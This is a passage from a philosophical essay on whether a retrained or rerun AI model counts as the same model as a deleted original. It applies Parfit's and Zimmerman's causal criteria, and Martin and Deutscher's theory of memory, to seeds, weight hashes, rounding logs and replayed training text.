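When a developer chooses a seed by comparing finished models, those models affect the rerun only by determining which seed is kept. In the original one-weight run, a start of 0 leads to 2.625 and a start of 1 leads to 2.75. A developer who wants the result nearest to 3 keeps the start of 1 and deletes both models, and a rerun gives 2.75. If someone had changed the better model to 2.8 before the comparison, the developer would still have kept the start of 1, and the rerun would still give 2.75, not 2.8. If someone had changed it to 2.5, the developer would have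 kept the start of 0, and the rerun would give 2.625, not 2.5.

A baker likewise tries ten versions of a cake and keeps the recipe for the one that tastes best. The taste of that cake is then among the causes of every later cake made from the recipe, but nobody thinks a later cake is the original one.

### A hash used as a test

A developer might also store a hash of the finished weights, rerun the recipe, and accept the result only if its hash matches. The stored hash refers to the original's final state without describing it, as does the decree that Zimmerman imagines, in which God orders a body just like the one a man had at death.

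A decree for a model just like the deleted one and a rerun checked against a hash would give different results if the original's final state had been different. Suppose someone had changed the original's weight from 2.625 to 2.6 before the developer made the hash. The decree would give 2.6. The rerun would still give 2.625, the hashes wouldn't match, and the developer would throw the result away. The decree is like Frederick the Great's order for the tallest man, which brings whoever is tallest, while the hash check is more like sending for Jones and turning him away if someone else is taller.

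The rerun fails Zimmerman's no-stand-in requirement even when the hashes match, because the recipe and the computer determined the weights before anyone looked at the hash. A match confirms that the weights are right and may lead the developer to use the model, but it did not help produce them.

The hash would play a larger part if a program used it to search for the original weights. A single 16-bit weight has only 65,536 possible values, so the program could try them all and stop at the one whose hash matched. It would recover whatever value the original ended with, even one that somebody had set by hand. This is about as close as a computer can come to carrying out the decree, though the hash would then serve as a blueprint. The search wouldn't work for a large model. One of Speck and Shepard's models has about 2 to the power of two billion possible sets of weights, while a typical hash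 has 256 bits, so an enormous number of sets would share each hash.

In a middle case, a rerun of Open-1B on other hardware could try both options whenever a rounding decision was close, and keep the version that matched the published hash for that step. The original model's intermediate states would then guide the rerun, much as the rounding log did.

### How indirect a cause can be

Whether any of this matters for identity depends on what sort of causal link is good enough. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character, with the right kind of cause. He distinguished three versions of the view:

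- On the narrow version, the continuity must have its normal cause, which for people is the continued working of the same brain.
- On the wide version, any reliable cause will do.
- On the widest version, any cause will do.

The *Star Trek* transporter fails the narrow version, passes the wide version if it works reliably, and passes the widest version even if it worked once by a fluke.

A retrained model whose recipe holds no trace of the original fails all three versions. The wide version requires a reliable cause leading from the person's earlier features to the later ones. A rerun can be extremely reliable without providing this. The one-weight recipe, for example, gives 2.625 just as reliably when the original ended at 2.6. The widest version accepts any cause, but the earlier features must still bring about the later ones, so it isn't enough that the later features have some cause.

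Traces of the original model make the widest version harder to apply. Suppose an unfinished checkpoint had a preference for owls, and the rerun has it too because the developer replayed the checkpoint's text. Then one feature of the original caused a matching feature of the new model. But one connection is far too few for what Parfit called strong connectedness, which requires at least half as many as hold from one day to the next in almost everyone's life.

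A theory of memory gives a finer way to sort causal links. In "Remembering" (1966), C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher argued that remembering something, as opposed to relearning it, requires that the experience leave a trace in the person and that this trace help produce the later recollection. Suppose a woman describes a car accident in her diary, loses all memory of it, and then reads the diary. Her experience is one of the causes of her now being able to say what happened, but she has relearned it.

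Martin and Deutscher also considered an experience that leaves a man so suggestible that he believes whatever anyone tells him. If someone then happens to tell him the truth about that experience, the experience has helped to cause his belief but contributed nothing to its content. To exclude such cases, they required the trace to have a structure that corresponds to what the person experienced.

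Retraining from a recipe without traces is relearning, since the new model learns the same material from the beginning. Seed selection resembles the case of the suggestible man, because the original's state made a difference but the content came from elsewhere. Replayed text is closer to the case of the diary, because it carries some of the original's content and a model that trains on it is still learning. Loading a checkpoint involves no learning, since it puts the new machine directly into the old state.

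The comparison is limited because Martin and Deutscher asked whether someone remembers, not whether she is the same person, and the woman with the diary is the same woman throughout. Their distinction shows that being among the causes of a match is not always enough, but a theory of identity has to specify what would be enough for models.

### Which recipes leave a pure fork

Most of these traces are avoidable, and a developer who avoids them all is left with a pure common cause.

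| Part of the recipe | Leaves a pure common cause | Links the rerun to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Text from reinforcement learning | The new model writes its own | The new run reads the original's |
| Skipped steps | A rule that every run applies | A list of the steps the original skipped |
| Close rounding decisions | A fixed convention | A log of what the original run did |
| Seed | Chosen in advance | Chosen because its finished model was best |
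| Hash of the weights | Read after a single exact rerun | Used to choose between different results |

Anything in the right-hand column might satisfy Kevin Corcoran's loose causal requirement, but he offered it only as a necessary condition for survival. Zimmerman is stricter and rejects even a blueprint of the dead man's body as the causal link, though it would carry far more information about the original than a few traces in a training log.

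An experiment by Vo and colleagues also shows how a trait can fade when text is the only link between successive models. They made a model favor owls, trained a fresh copy of the untreated model on number lists the first had generated, trained another fresh copy on the second model's lists, and so on for ten generations. The first model mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The second did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, whereas the untreated model never did in 300 tries. Each generation inherited something from the one before, so it would be natural to call the tenth a descendant of the first. But hardly anyone would call them the same model, especially as the first could still be running when the tenth began.

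This leaves open whether some partial link could be enough. Suppose a developer had saved so much of the finished model's output that training on it would give almost the same model from any seed. The saved text would in effect be a backup, and anyone who accepts that a model can come back from a saved file would have reason to accept that it could come back from this text. But the original data, seed and settings would no longer matter much, so a model that returned this way would be the same model because of the saved output rather than the shared recipe.
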